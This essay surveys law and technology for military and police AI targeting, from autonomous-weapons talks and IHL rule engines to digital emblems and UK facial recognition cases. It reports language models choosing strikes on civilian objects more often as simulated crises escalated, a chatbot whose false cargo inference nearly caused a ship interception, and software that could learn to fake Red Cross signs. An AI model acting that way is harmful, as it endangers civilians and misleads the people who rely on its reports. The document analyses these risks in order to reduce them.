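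Proposals also differ on what an update should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a modest revision, although he finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants a larger one, in which the Pentagon would treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Otherwise, if one program finds a vehicle, a second ranks it and a third steers the drone, each may escape review as a component, even though together they do what a Harpy does.

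Officials told Congress's watchdog that Pentagon AI projects, some of them for target recognition, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes the watchdog's October report on these projects.

### The talks in Geneva

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. A draft that the chair of their expert group circulated on 5 June 2026 defines them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. Delegates have argued for years over which conjunction should join those verbs. Sari thinks this debate misses the point, because a person always does part of the identifying and selecting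 by writing the profile. He would base the definition on how operator and machine divide the work.

The convention's review conference met from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. By the halfway point, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

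*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, during the last night, a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 became one to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3.30 on Saturday morning. The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding.

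Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both countries. In his account, the United States helped weaken the text earlier, but the objections he reports from the final hours are Russian. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the loss of "negotiate", because the first phrase described the kind of treaty the ICRC had asked for.

Supporters can still negotiate outside the convention, as they did over landmines. In 1996 the convention's members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, and a year later most states banned them in a separate treaty. Mine casualties have fallen steeply since, but the ICRC concedes that some military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their rivals do. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same weakness, since the states most likely to build them could stay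 out.

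## Programs and language models that apply the rules of engagement

A stored profile doesn't specify when the law allows an attack, so the ICRC leaves every legal judgement to people. A few researchers have instead tried writing the law and the rules of engagement into a program that checks each proposed attack. More recently, armed forces have begun using language models in the same decisions, although nobody wrote those models' rules line by line.

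### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known early design in the late 2000s with money from the US Army. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires, and is meant to block attacks that break the rules.

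The governor holds two sets of rules. Prohibitions come mainly from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking a hospital. Obligations come from orders and rules of engagement, such as an instruction to destroy enemy fighters in a certain zone. The robot may fire only under this condition:

permission to fire = (at least one obligation applies) AND (no prohibition is broken)

The robot does not attack a gunman outside the zone, because no rule obliges it to, or a fighter inside the zone while he is in a hospital, because a rule forbids it. If no rule applies, the robot holds its fire, whereas a landmine explodes unless something stops it. When a rule requires an attack and none forbids it, the governor must still find a weapon and aiming point that keep harm to civilians acceptable. A human operator can overrule the governor but must accept responsibility for doing so.

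In one simulated demonstration, a drone came across enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. Its orders obliged it to attack them, but the governor blocked the attack because attacks in cemeteries were prohibited.

The scenario included the cemetery's location and the fact that these people were fighters, so the drone did not have to identify them as fighters itself. Arkin left recognizing combatants largely to other components and other researchers. He hoped that a robot would follow the law more reliably than a frightened or angry soldier, and given correct facts it probably would. But most of the errors in Iraq, Gaza and Minab were mistakes about who or what the target was.

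A program that works only with "true" and "false" will treat "no civilians detected" as "no civilians present", and fire. To respect the presumption of civilian status, it needs a third value, "unknown", for when doubt exceeds a chosen level, and that value must also block the attack.

### Legal tests as arithmetic

A later design by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, covers more of a commander's work. It follows the cycle that US and NATO staffs use, from setting goals and developing targets to choosing weapons, striking and assessing the result. It puts each legal test at the step where a commander would apply it. The hypothetical system would combine methods that learn from data, which can cope with a changing battlefield, with explicit rules that people can inspect.

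Most of the tests use two quantities, the military advantage expected from a decision (MA) and the incidental harm to civilians (IH). The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the advantage, and the paper writes this as:

IH / MA ≤ p

Here p is the highest lawful ratio of expected civilian deaths to military advantage. Suppose planners expect four civilian deaths and rate the advantage at 50 points. The ratio is 0.08, so with p set at 0.1 the attack is lawful. If a colleague rates the same advantage at 30 points, the ratio is 0.13 and the attack is unlawful. No treaty defines a point or gives a value for p. Kwik and colleagues concede that both variables are "complex to quantify".

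The proportionality test cannot detect a failure of distinction. If the system has wrongly marked a family as fighters, it counts their deaths as no civilian harm, so the ratio falls to zero and passes for any value of p.

Formulas do let a reader find other mistakes by hand before anyone builds a weapon, and this paper contains one. The law requires an attacker choosing among several targets that offer a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The paper's formula takes every pair of targets and selects the first if the advantages are similar and the first would cause less harm, and otherwise selects the second. But if one target is far more valuable than the other, the condition fails whichever comes first, so the formula selects B from the pair (A, B) and A from the pair (B, A). The formula is a sketch, and the error would be easy to repair.

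The formula for minimising harm is more debatable. It selects the option with the least harm per unit of advantage. Suppose one way of attacking a depot would probably kill two civilians for 20 points of advantage, and another would probably kill three for 40. The ratios are 0.10 and 0.075 deaths per point, so the formula selects the attack that kills more people. The paper's defence is that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much advantage. That is reasonable when the commander needs the extra advantage, but the formula would select the same attack even if 20 points were enough.

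Kwik and colleagues claim only that somebody could write such a program, but don't explain how to build the parts that would supply the numbers. To guard against drift, the system checks that the facts behind its tests still hold by repeating the tests in more detail until the "execution moment", when nobody can take the decision back.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

A language model accepts facts in ordinary prose and needs no formula for military advantage, but nobody can read its rules. Researchers have to run it many times to learn how it behaves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) does this with three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

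The models played nations in a military crisis, choosing actions from a fixed list over a series of turns. The 90 simulations covered three regions. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and, separately, on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military and may be lawful targets. He also gave actions a simulated casualty value, modelled on the figures that military planners use for expected civilian deaths, to measure how much harm a model would tolerate.

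All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The mean casualty value was 28.4 for LLaMA 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across the study, it rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Testing a model with single questions could miss that rise, because a model that gives a lawful answer on the first day of a crisis may give a different one after several days of simulated attacks. The rise does not show that models escalate more than people, since human officers might also accept more civilian deaths as a war got worse. Comparing the two would require officers to play the same scenarios.

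Drinkall does not claim that the scenarios have objectively correct answers, or that the results predict how a version adapted for military use would behave. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the rates are out of date, but the large gap between models is probably a more durable finding. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept, and a procurement office may be making that choice without noticing.

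### Written rules at a checkpoint

One remedy is to give the model the rules with each order. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots.

When somebody gives an order, a search program scores every written policy for its similarity to the order and picks the top three. The language model receives those three policies, the order and current data on the machines, such as their positions and battery levels, and proposes a decision. A second step, the "JudgeLLM", checks the proposal against policy. After the action, it uses new data to check that the machines did what the decision required. For example, if the order is to send everything to the east gate and a policy says that every gate needs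 at least one machine, the model should not propose emptying the other gates.

The team tested four small open models on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor, to imitate the equipment at a remote post. The tasks ranged from routine patrols to several events at once, and included orders that broke the policies. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, did best, with a success rate of 100% and an average delay of 4.17 seconds.

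This result is encouraging about speed but less so about judgement, because the tasks were probably not very hard if the smallest of four models got everything right. A perfect score is also weaker evidence when there are fewer trials. A system that fails 3% of the time would still get through a set of 100 trials without a failure about once in every 20 sets. In the paper's main example, the response to an unauthorised vehicle is to tell its occupants to stop or leave, so a wrong answer there would not kill anybody.

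One weakness of the design that harder tests might expose is its search. Solanki and colleagues describe it as matching by meaning, but the measures they list compare wording. One of them divides the number of keywords that the order and the policy share by the number of different keywords in both. For example, "Send a drone to monitor the north gate" and a policy that a drone must continuously monitor the north gate checkpoint share four keywords out of eight, which gives 0.5. An order to stop a van at the west gate shares no keywords with a rule to hold back whenever a person's intent is unclear, so the pair scores zero on this measure, although that rule may matter most. If the rule does not reach the top three, the model decides without it.

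The other is the judge, which is the same language model with different instructions. It may catch careless slips, but a model that misreads a rule when planning is likely to misread it again when checking. The paper's introduction gives an example of a policy that could easily be misread. It requires at least two sensors to verify a vehicle, and confirmation "that it is a friendly asset", before any engagement. Read literally, this allows attacks only on friends. A human reader corrects the sentence almost without noticing, and perhaps a model would too, but a rule about whom to shoot shouldn't depend on that correction.

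### The Chinese ship

In both of these studies, the researchers supplied the facts. In a real operation in the spring of 2026, a language model itself produced the central factual claim, which was incorrect.

During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military "swung into action" to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published in September. Two of the article's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then called off the operation because a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

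*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and secret intercepted communications, and inferred from them what the ship was carrying. The analyst then went back to AI to write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports.

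That second use may have done as much damage as the first. Officers cannot repeat every analyst's work, so they treat a report's standard format as a sign that the usual checks were done. The software could produce that format without doing any of the checks.

The public accounts describe only one check that worked. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report, according to a CNN article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They examined the underlying intelligence and found both the chatbot's role and its mistake. No account describes anyone doing this earlier, while the report was circulating and the planning had begun. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that it is unclear how the officials discovered the error. If a routine review caught it, the safeguards worked, though very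 late, but if one person happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through.

CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. Nor could it determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026). Central Command did not immediately reply to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and Schuler reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

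Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the sources. A study from the Wharton business school supports her point about confidence. According to Defense One (2026), it found that people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Telling analysts that chatbots make mistakes may therefore achieve little unless they must also open the original documents. Schuler reports that US military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI output.

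### Auditing the rules and auditing the facts

Supporters of explicit rules argue correctly that people can audit them. A governor with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible cases, so a computer can list them all and lawyers can read every one that ends in permission to fire. Testers can check a language model on only a sample of its possible inputs.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this kind of control to AI agents in general. A register would tie each agent to an identified legal person, and software would check the agent's acts against machine-readable legal documents as the agent works. The check would use the law in force at that moment, which would avoid the problem soldiers face when their rules-of-engagement cards are out of date. The proposal is still mostly a design, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

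But none of this would have helped with the ship. Given the false report, even a flawless program with a rule to intercept vessels carrying nuclear weapons components would have approved the boarding, and its log would have shown that it applied the rule correctly. It would also have approved the school in Minab as a target, since the database listed it as a military one. Explicit rules, and perhaps language models, work best when the facts are already agreed. In one such case, according to Futurism's *Strike One*, a US military chatbot called an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike illegal.

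One response is to write rules about evidence too. A program could reject any fact without a source and date, or require two independent sources. These rules are worth having, but a false report can satisfy them, as the case of the ship shows. The chatbot used public information and intercepted communications, so a program counting sources would have found two. But the claim about the cargo rested on a single inference that combined them, and that inference was wrong. A better rule would require a second analyst to work from the raw material and reach the same conclusion without seeing the first analyst's report.

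Software can do some of this work. After the Minab strike, Palantir upgraded Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. Whether that helps depends on whether the review looks at new evidence or rereads the same database entry.

Such checks also take time. A ship at sea can usually wait an hour for a second analyst, but a Patriot crew cannot. For fast decisions, someone has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough, and auditors can only examine that choice.

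The objection about facts therefore seems the stronger one for preventing wrongful attacks. Explicit rules still help investigators after such an attack. If they can read the rules and confirm that the program followed them, the fault must lie in the rules or in the facts the program was given, and they can inspect both. When a language model has interpreted the orders, judged the evidence and written the report, it is much harder to tell which step went wrong.

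## False signals and the marking of those who must be spared

The chatbot's report about the Chinese ship was false, but nobody meant to deceive the analyst who asked for it. In war, enemies often try to deceive each other, and the law allows much of this deception. Additional Protocol I gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. An army may therefore put out inflatable tanks to attract enemy missiles.

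Perfidy is a narrower kind of deception. The deceiver leads an enemy to believe that the law protects somebody, and intends to betray that belief. Typical examples are pretending to surrender, pretending to be wounded, and putting a red cross on a vehicle full of fighters. Price (2020) notes that the Protocol outlaws only killing, injuring or capturing people by perfidy, not perfidy itself. The United States reads the rule more narrowly. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an entry in a legal guide from the NATO-linked cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, quotes the US *Law of War Manual* as suggesting that feigning protection to capture enemies may be lawful.

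A separate rule prohibits any improper use of the red cross and similar emblems in an armed conflict, even if the misuse doesn't deceive or harm anyone.

### When obeying the law becomes a weakness

The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a hypothetical convoy that exploits defenders' compliance with the law. Its vehicles transmit humanitarian transponder codes, move as an evacuation would, and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. One program classifies the convoy as medical, and the program that controls the weapons accepts the classification. Minutes later, the convoy launches loitering munitions at the defenders.

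The essay calls this a compliance paradox, because the more reliably an army's software respects protected signs, the more an enemy gains by faking them. Software also makes the trick easier to repeat, since a fake that works on one machine will probably work on every machine running the same program.

Real ambulance crews suffer much of the harm from false markings. Suppose 50 ambulances pass a battery each week and the enemy adds one fake. About 2% of the marked vehicles are hostile, and a commander may well accept that risk. If the enemy sends 50 fakes, half of the marked vehicles are hostile, and the commander will be tempted to have the software ignore the marking.

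Lawyers disagree about whether fooling a machine is perfidy, because the treaty refers to inviting an adversary's "confidence" and a classifier has none. The Lieber Institute essay argues that it is enough if the system holds fire because of the signal, since the machine is standing in for people who would otherwise have decided. That reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a fake ambulance endangers real ones whether it fools a soldier or a program. But treacherous killing is also a war crime, and criminal courts are supposed to read the definitions of crimes strictly, so a defendant could argue that a machine has no "confidence" to invite.

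People can alter their appearance, or a vehicle's, so that recognition software misidentifies it. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* treats such countermeasures as generally lawful ruses, but the same technique can be lawful or perfidious depending on what it imitates. Making the software mistake a tank for a bush is camouflage. The Lieber essay would call it perfidy if the software mistook the tank for an ambulance and the crew had planned this in order to kill, even if no human observer could see the resemblance.

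A program might also discover the trick by itself. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) considers software that learns by trial and error to defend a military network. If law-abiding attackers leave Red Cross systems alone, the software could learn that disguising its network as a Red Cross system reduces attacks. Its operators would then probably have broken the rule on emblems without knowing it, since that rule does not depend on intent. The essay reports no actual case. It recommends training such software never to imitate certain signs and addresses, and giving protected organisations signs that are hard to forge.

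### Markings that a weapon could detect

The operator of a long-range weapon may never see a red cross on a hospital roof. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes markings that the weapon's own sensors could detect. A hospital would transmit a radar signal. An approaching weapon would work out where the signal came from, look up that position in a database of protected sites, and send a radio query to a tag at the hospital. If the tag responded, the weapon would turn away, or a person would decide whether to abort. Anyone trying to fake this protection would therefore need an entry in the database as well as a transmitter.

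Wounded and surrendering soldiers cannot carry radar beacons, so the paper suggests tagging every portable weapon instead and having machines spare anyone without a tag. This reverses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a missing signal may mean an enemy. Fighters would have an obvious reason to get rid of their tags, and an army that kept them on would help the enemy find its soldiers. Hinck and colleagues accept that the scheme depends on all nations being willing to take part, which seems unlikely.

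### The digital emblem

A painted red cross can mark a hospital building but not its database. From outside, a hospital's server may look like any other machine in the same data centre, so even an attacker who means to obey the law can hit it by mistake. Since 2020 the ICRC has been developing a digital emblem to prevent this.

The digital emblem would mark the digital systems of military and civilian medical services, the ICRC and the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. It would create no new protection. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) that the law already requires warring parties to "respect and protect" these services. They take this to forbid deleting or encrypting patient data, or interfering with medical equipment. An unmarked hospital has the same protection, so an attack program must not treat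 a missing emblem as permission to attack.

According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation has settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), which relies on digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A state or other competent authority first authorises a hospital to use the emblem. The hospital then signs an emblem that names its server, and publishes it with the technical information that computers exchange when they connect. A military operator considering that server as a target looks for the emblem, checks the signature and the authorisation, and leaves the server alone. If somebody copies the emblem to another machine, the check fails because the emblem names the wrong server.

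The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on digital emblems. The group's draft requirements, *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), begin by requiring that an operator who knows a server's domain name be able to discover whether the server has an emblem. Some devices have no domain name, however, and Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues (2022) noted in *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* that data in a shared cloud would need a separate solution.

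The emblem must also be hard to forge, and the system needs a way to cancel stolen keys or make keys expire quickly. A hospital that feels endangered must be able to remove its emblem and leave nothing for a later search to find. Expiry alone is not enough, because an expired emblem still reveals the hospital.

The least obvious requirement is that attackers can check for an emblem without being detected. They will not look for one if looking warns the target. A military network could even display an emblem to detect attackers who check for it. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) criticises emblems stored as files because a dishonest administrator can monitor who opens them.

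However, if attackers can check for an emblem secretly, a hospital could prove after an attack that its emblem was available but not that the attacker had read it. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that letting the hospital prove the attacker read the emblem would conflict with undetectable checking. A prosecutor who had to show that the attacker knew the server was protected would need other evidence.

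States have encouraged the project without committing to the result. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes all 196 parties to the Geneva Conventions, adopted by consensus a resolution encouraging the ICRC to keep consulting on the emblem. Technology companies promised more in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge*, which commits them, on paper, to helping the ICRC make the emblem a reality. The project's second phase began on 9 July 2026. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists the Swiss and Saudi governments and Microsoft among the partners.

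In late 2026 the digital emblem is a prototype, with no finished standard and no place in any treaty. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national societies have tested a prototype and that further testing will take several years. Slides from the IETF (2026) show that in late July the working group was dealing with final comments on its requirements and turning to the design. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, plans to finish a technical report, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, in January 2028. States would then have to write the emblem into law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer.

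### Would it lead attackers to hospitals?

Early in the project, the ICRC (2021) itself raised the main objection, that a digital signal could identify "soft targets" that malicious attackers would then find more easily and hit more systematically. *DIEM Use Cases and Requirements* (Fainchtein, 2026), a revised version of the working group's requirements, also warns that showing an emblem may in some cases make an attack more likely.

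The ICRC replies that capable attackers can already identify hospitals online, so they would learn little from the emblem, though it concedes that less skilled attackers might learn something. Most of the 44 experts it consulted, who came from 16 countries, thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that some people might have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, but that the marking protected them. A hospital that still thinks the risk is too high can remove its emblem.

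The historical comparison only partly helps the ICRC. Most people who saw a marked ambulance in a nineteenth-century war were soldiers under orders, but criminals anywhere could look up a digital emblem. Stéphane Duguin, who runs a foundation that helps protect humanitarian organisations online, told Swissinfo that these organisations face criminals who extort money indiscriminately and states that object to their work. An emblem will probably deter few of either. It should help most with operators who would spare a hospital if they recognised it.

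The ICRC's report, as quoted by Tech Monitor, argues that the emblem would be worthwhile even if it reduced harm "only by a small proportion". This is true if the reduction is what remains after counting any attacks the emblem attracts. In an invented example, a country's hospitals suffer ten accidental and 40 deliberate attacks a year. If the emblem prevented six of the accidental attacks, a 15% rise in deliberate ones would cancel the gain. Tests among friendly organisations are unlikely to supply real figures, because they leave out the attackers who would ignore the emblem.

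### Malware with a false origin

Attackers can also pose as someone else, so that the victim blames the wrong party and perhaps retaliates against it. The best-documented case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. It disrupted the stadium's Wi-Fi and took down the official website, so some visitors could not print their tickets.

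Some security researchers soon found similarities between the malware and the tools of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and others saw traces of Chinese groups. The clue that seemed strongest was a hidden record that programming tools leave in the files they build, which exactly matched one from a Lazarus program. But researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the record did not match the tools used to build the rest of the code, and they concluded that the attackers had planted it.

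In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks. Britain said the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Russia denied involvement.

Attributing malware by resemblance has much the same weakness as scoring people by their resemblance to known militants, and a forger can also study the known examples and copy them. A system that retaliated at the first strong match would have attacked North Korean computers. Kaspersky exposed the planted record within about a month, which is fast for an investigation but far too slow for an automatic response. Deceivers can also make a harmless file look malicious so that security software blocks it.

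Russia and South Korea were not at war, so the rules on perfidy did not apply. Even in a war, it would be unclear how far the law forbids this kind of disguise. The Lieber Institute essay on learned misuse notes that lawyers disagree about whether a force may use enemy signs when it is not attacking, and about whether a domain name, an internet address or a file's metadata counts as a sign.

### Checking where a picture came from

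Synthetic images and video can now fool trained observers, so a commander may see convincing footage of rockets beside a clinic when no rockets were there. One defence is a signed manifest, a record of a file's origin and edits that is attached to it. Software checks that the manifest matches the file and that the signature comes from a trusted signer. Forging a manifest without the signer's key is practically impossible, according to Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*. But a screenshot doesn't keep the manifest, so a missing manifest is weak evidence that an image is fake.

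The paper proposes that commanders be at least 95% sure that material is authentic before they use force based on it in a populated area, and 85% sure in an uninhabited one. The law contains no such figures. As with Lavender's matches, how much passing a check proves also depends on how common fakes are. If a check passes 99% of genuine pictures and 1% of fakes, a picture that passes is at least 95% likely to be genuine only if at least about 16% of the source's pictures are genuine.

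A more basic problem is that the paper's scoring formula raises a picture's score when software detects a watermark of the kind that image generators add. Such a watermark helps show which program made the picture, but a commander who wants to know whether a convoy exists should treat it as a warning that the picture may be fake.

### What a valid signature proves

Authentication can show that the holder of a particular key produced a signal and that nobody has altered it since. A correct IFF reply shows that an aircraft has the right codes, and a valid manifest shows who signed a picture. Neither reveals what the pilot or the photographer intends, and someone with a stolen key can produce signals that pass every check.

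A valid signature on a digital emblem would show that an authority had permitted a hospital to mark its server, but not that the server does only medical work. The ICRC wants no central body to control the emblems, so the authority would usually belong to one of the warring parties, and it might have lied. Somebody might also have moved military software onto the server after the hospital received permission. The signature would still be useful because it would identify an authority to hold responsible, whereas anyone can paint a red cross on a truck.

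A hospital can lose its protection if its own side uses it to harm the enemy. Even then, the enemy must normally give a warning first, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning is ignored. So if a program finds a valid emblem on a server that seems to be directing attacks, somebody has to find out what the server is doing and, in most cases, warn the other side. Checking the emblem's signature again will not show whether the server has lost its protection.

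## Police watchlists for live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking through a public place with a watchlist, a set of pictures of people the police want to find. It shares a weakness with the digital emblem's signature check, because it can identify a face correctly even when the police had no good reason to look for that person. In Britain, an officer normally questions a person the system matches, and sometimes arrests them. The harm is much smaller than in a war, but the police scan millions of faces to find a few thousand people.

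### From a face to a stop

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how live facial recognition works. The police assemble a watchlist, mainly from photographs of people they have held in custody, and software turns each face into a set of measurements. A camera then films the crowd. The software finds each face in the video, measures it in the same way and compares it with every face on the watchlist.

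Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a higher score means the two pictures are more likely to show the same person. A score above a set threshold triggers an alert. The manufacturer usually suggests the threshold, but most systems let the police change it. Lowering it produces more false alerts, much as lowering Lavender's cut-off did, and raising it makes the system miss more of the people on the list. A longer list also produces more false alerts, because each passer-by is compared with more people and is more likely to resemble one of them.

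After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures. If they seem to show the same person, officers nearby may stop and question that person and use any powers they have to search or arrest.

Live facial recognition can wrongly flag someone because the software mismatched them or because the police should not have put them on the watchlist. Someone who was mismatched can often correct the error by proving who they are, but proof of identity only confirms the match for someone who was wrongly listed.

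On 23 February 2024, Metropolitan Police software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a London community volunteer, to a picture of his brother near London Bridge, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Officers stopped and questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met's Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed* quotes the judgment as saying that the brother was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

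### Bridges and the "who" question

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the case that still shapes British rules on watchlists. He said South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force, which was leading the national trials of live facial recognition, used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. The watchlist usually had 400 to 800 people on it, and the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

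Some of the people the police force listed are easy to define, such as escaped prisoners and those wanted on a court's warrant. But its watchlists also included people whose presence at an event caused concern and people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. In the shopping street, one of three lists held 536 suspects, in effect everybody suspected of a crime in the force's area. The cameras produced ten alerts that day. Two were false, and the other eight led to two arrests.

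In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled this use unlawful. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and allows the police to interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". The judges found that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion on two questions, which they called the "who question" and the "where question".

On the first, the judges accepted that categories such as "wanted on warrant" are objective. They objected to "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. Another of the force's documents left that category out, so an officer could not have learned from the force's papers who could be put on a watchlist.

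On the question of where the cameras could be used, the force could point only to a statement that it had used them at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges replied that this described past practice and set no limit. They noted, for example, that the force did not need reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be present. They also suggested that a good rule on who could be put on the watchlist would often settle where the cameras could be used.

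Although Bridges won on other grounds, the judges rejected his argument that scanning him was disproportionate, because the system had deleted his data almost at once and the effect on him was negligible. They also rejected the argument that this effect carried more weight because the cameras had scanned many other people. This reasoning suits a passer-by whose face matches nobody on the list, but it has little bearing on a person wrongly listed, who risks being stopped at every camera.

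The court also found that the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, adds that the force had failed in its duty to consider equality. It had never satisfied itself that the software was free of bias by race or sex.

### New rules after Bridges

The government responded by amending its code of practice on surveillance cameras to tell forces to publish the categories of people they may list and their criteria for choosing locations. The change took effect in January 2022. Two months later, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police in England and Wales, issued national guidance with a broad set of categories. These included suspects, people wanted by the courts, missing people at risk, victims, people who might have important information and, in some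 circumstances, close associates of someone the police were seeking.

The Metropolitan Police adopted its current policy in September 2024. It allows live facial recognition in three situations:

- in places with high crime, or where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and important infrastructure
- where specific intelligence indicates that a person on the list is likely to be at a particular place

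The policy also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each use and assess whether it is proportionate. Thompson challenged the policy together with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that it still let officers use the cameras across much of London. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. It found that the rules on whom officers could look for, where and why worked together to prevent arbitrary decisions, and it called this "a far cry" from one officer's hunch.

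The ruling concerns a policy adopted seven months after officers stopped Thompson, so it does not decide whether that stop was lawful. The claimants also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

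The two judgments are compatible, although one force lost and the other won. In both cases the court asked whether written rules controlled the officers' choices, and the High Court said expressly that the breadth of a power does not decide that question. A force can therefore satisfy this test while listing many kinds of people, if it defines them clearly and publishes the definitions. The test also lets the police write those definitions.

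### How often the cameras are wrong

By late 2025, 13 police forces had used live facial recognition, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*. In the year to September 2025, London's deployments led to 962 arrests, more than a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). False alerts have become rare. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports ten for the same period.

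If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about one alert in 100 was false. In Cardiff in 2017, 20 in 100 were false. The table compares the 2017 Cardiff results with those of two later London trials.

| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 2,700 |
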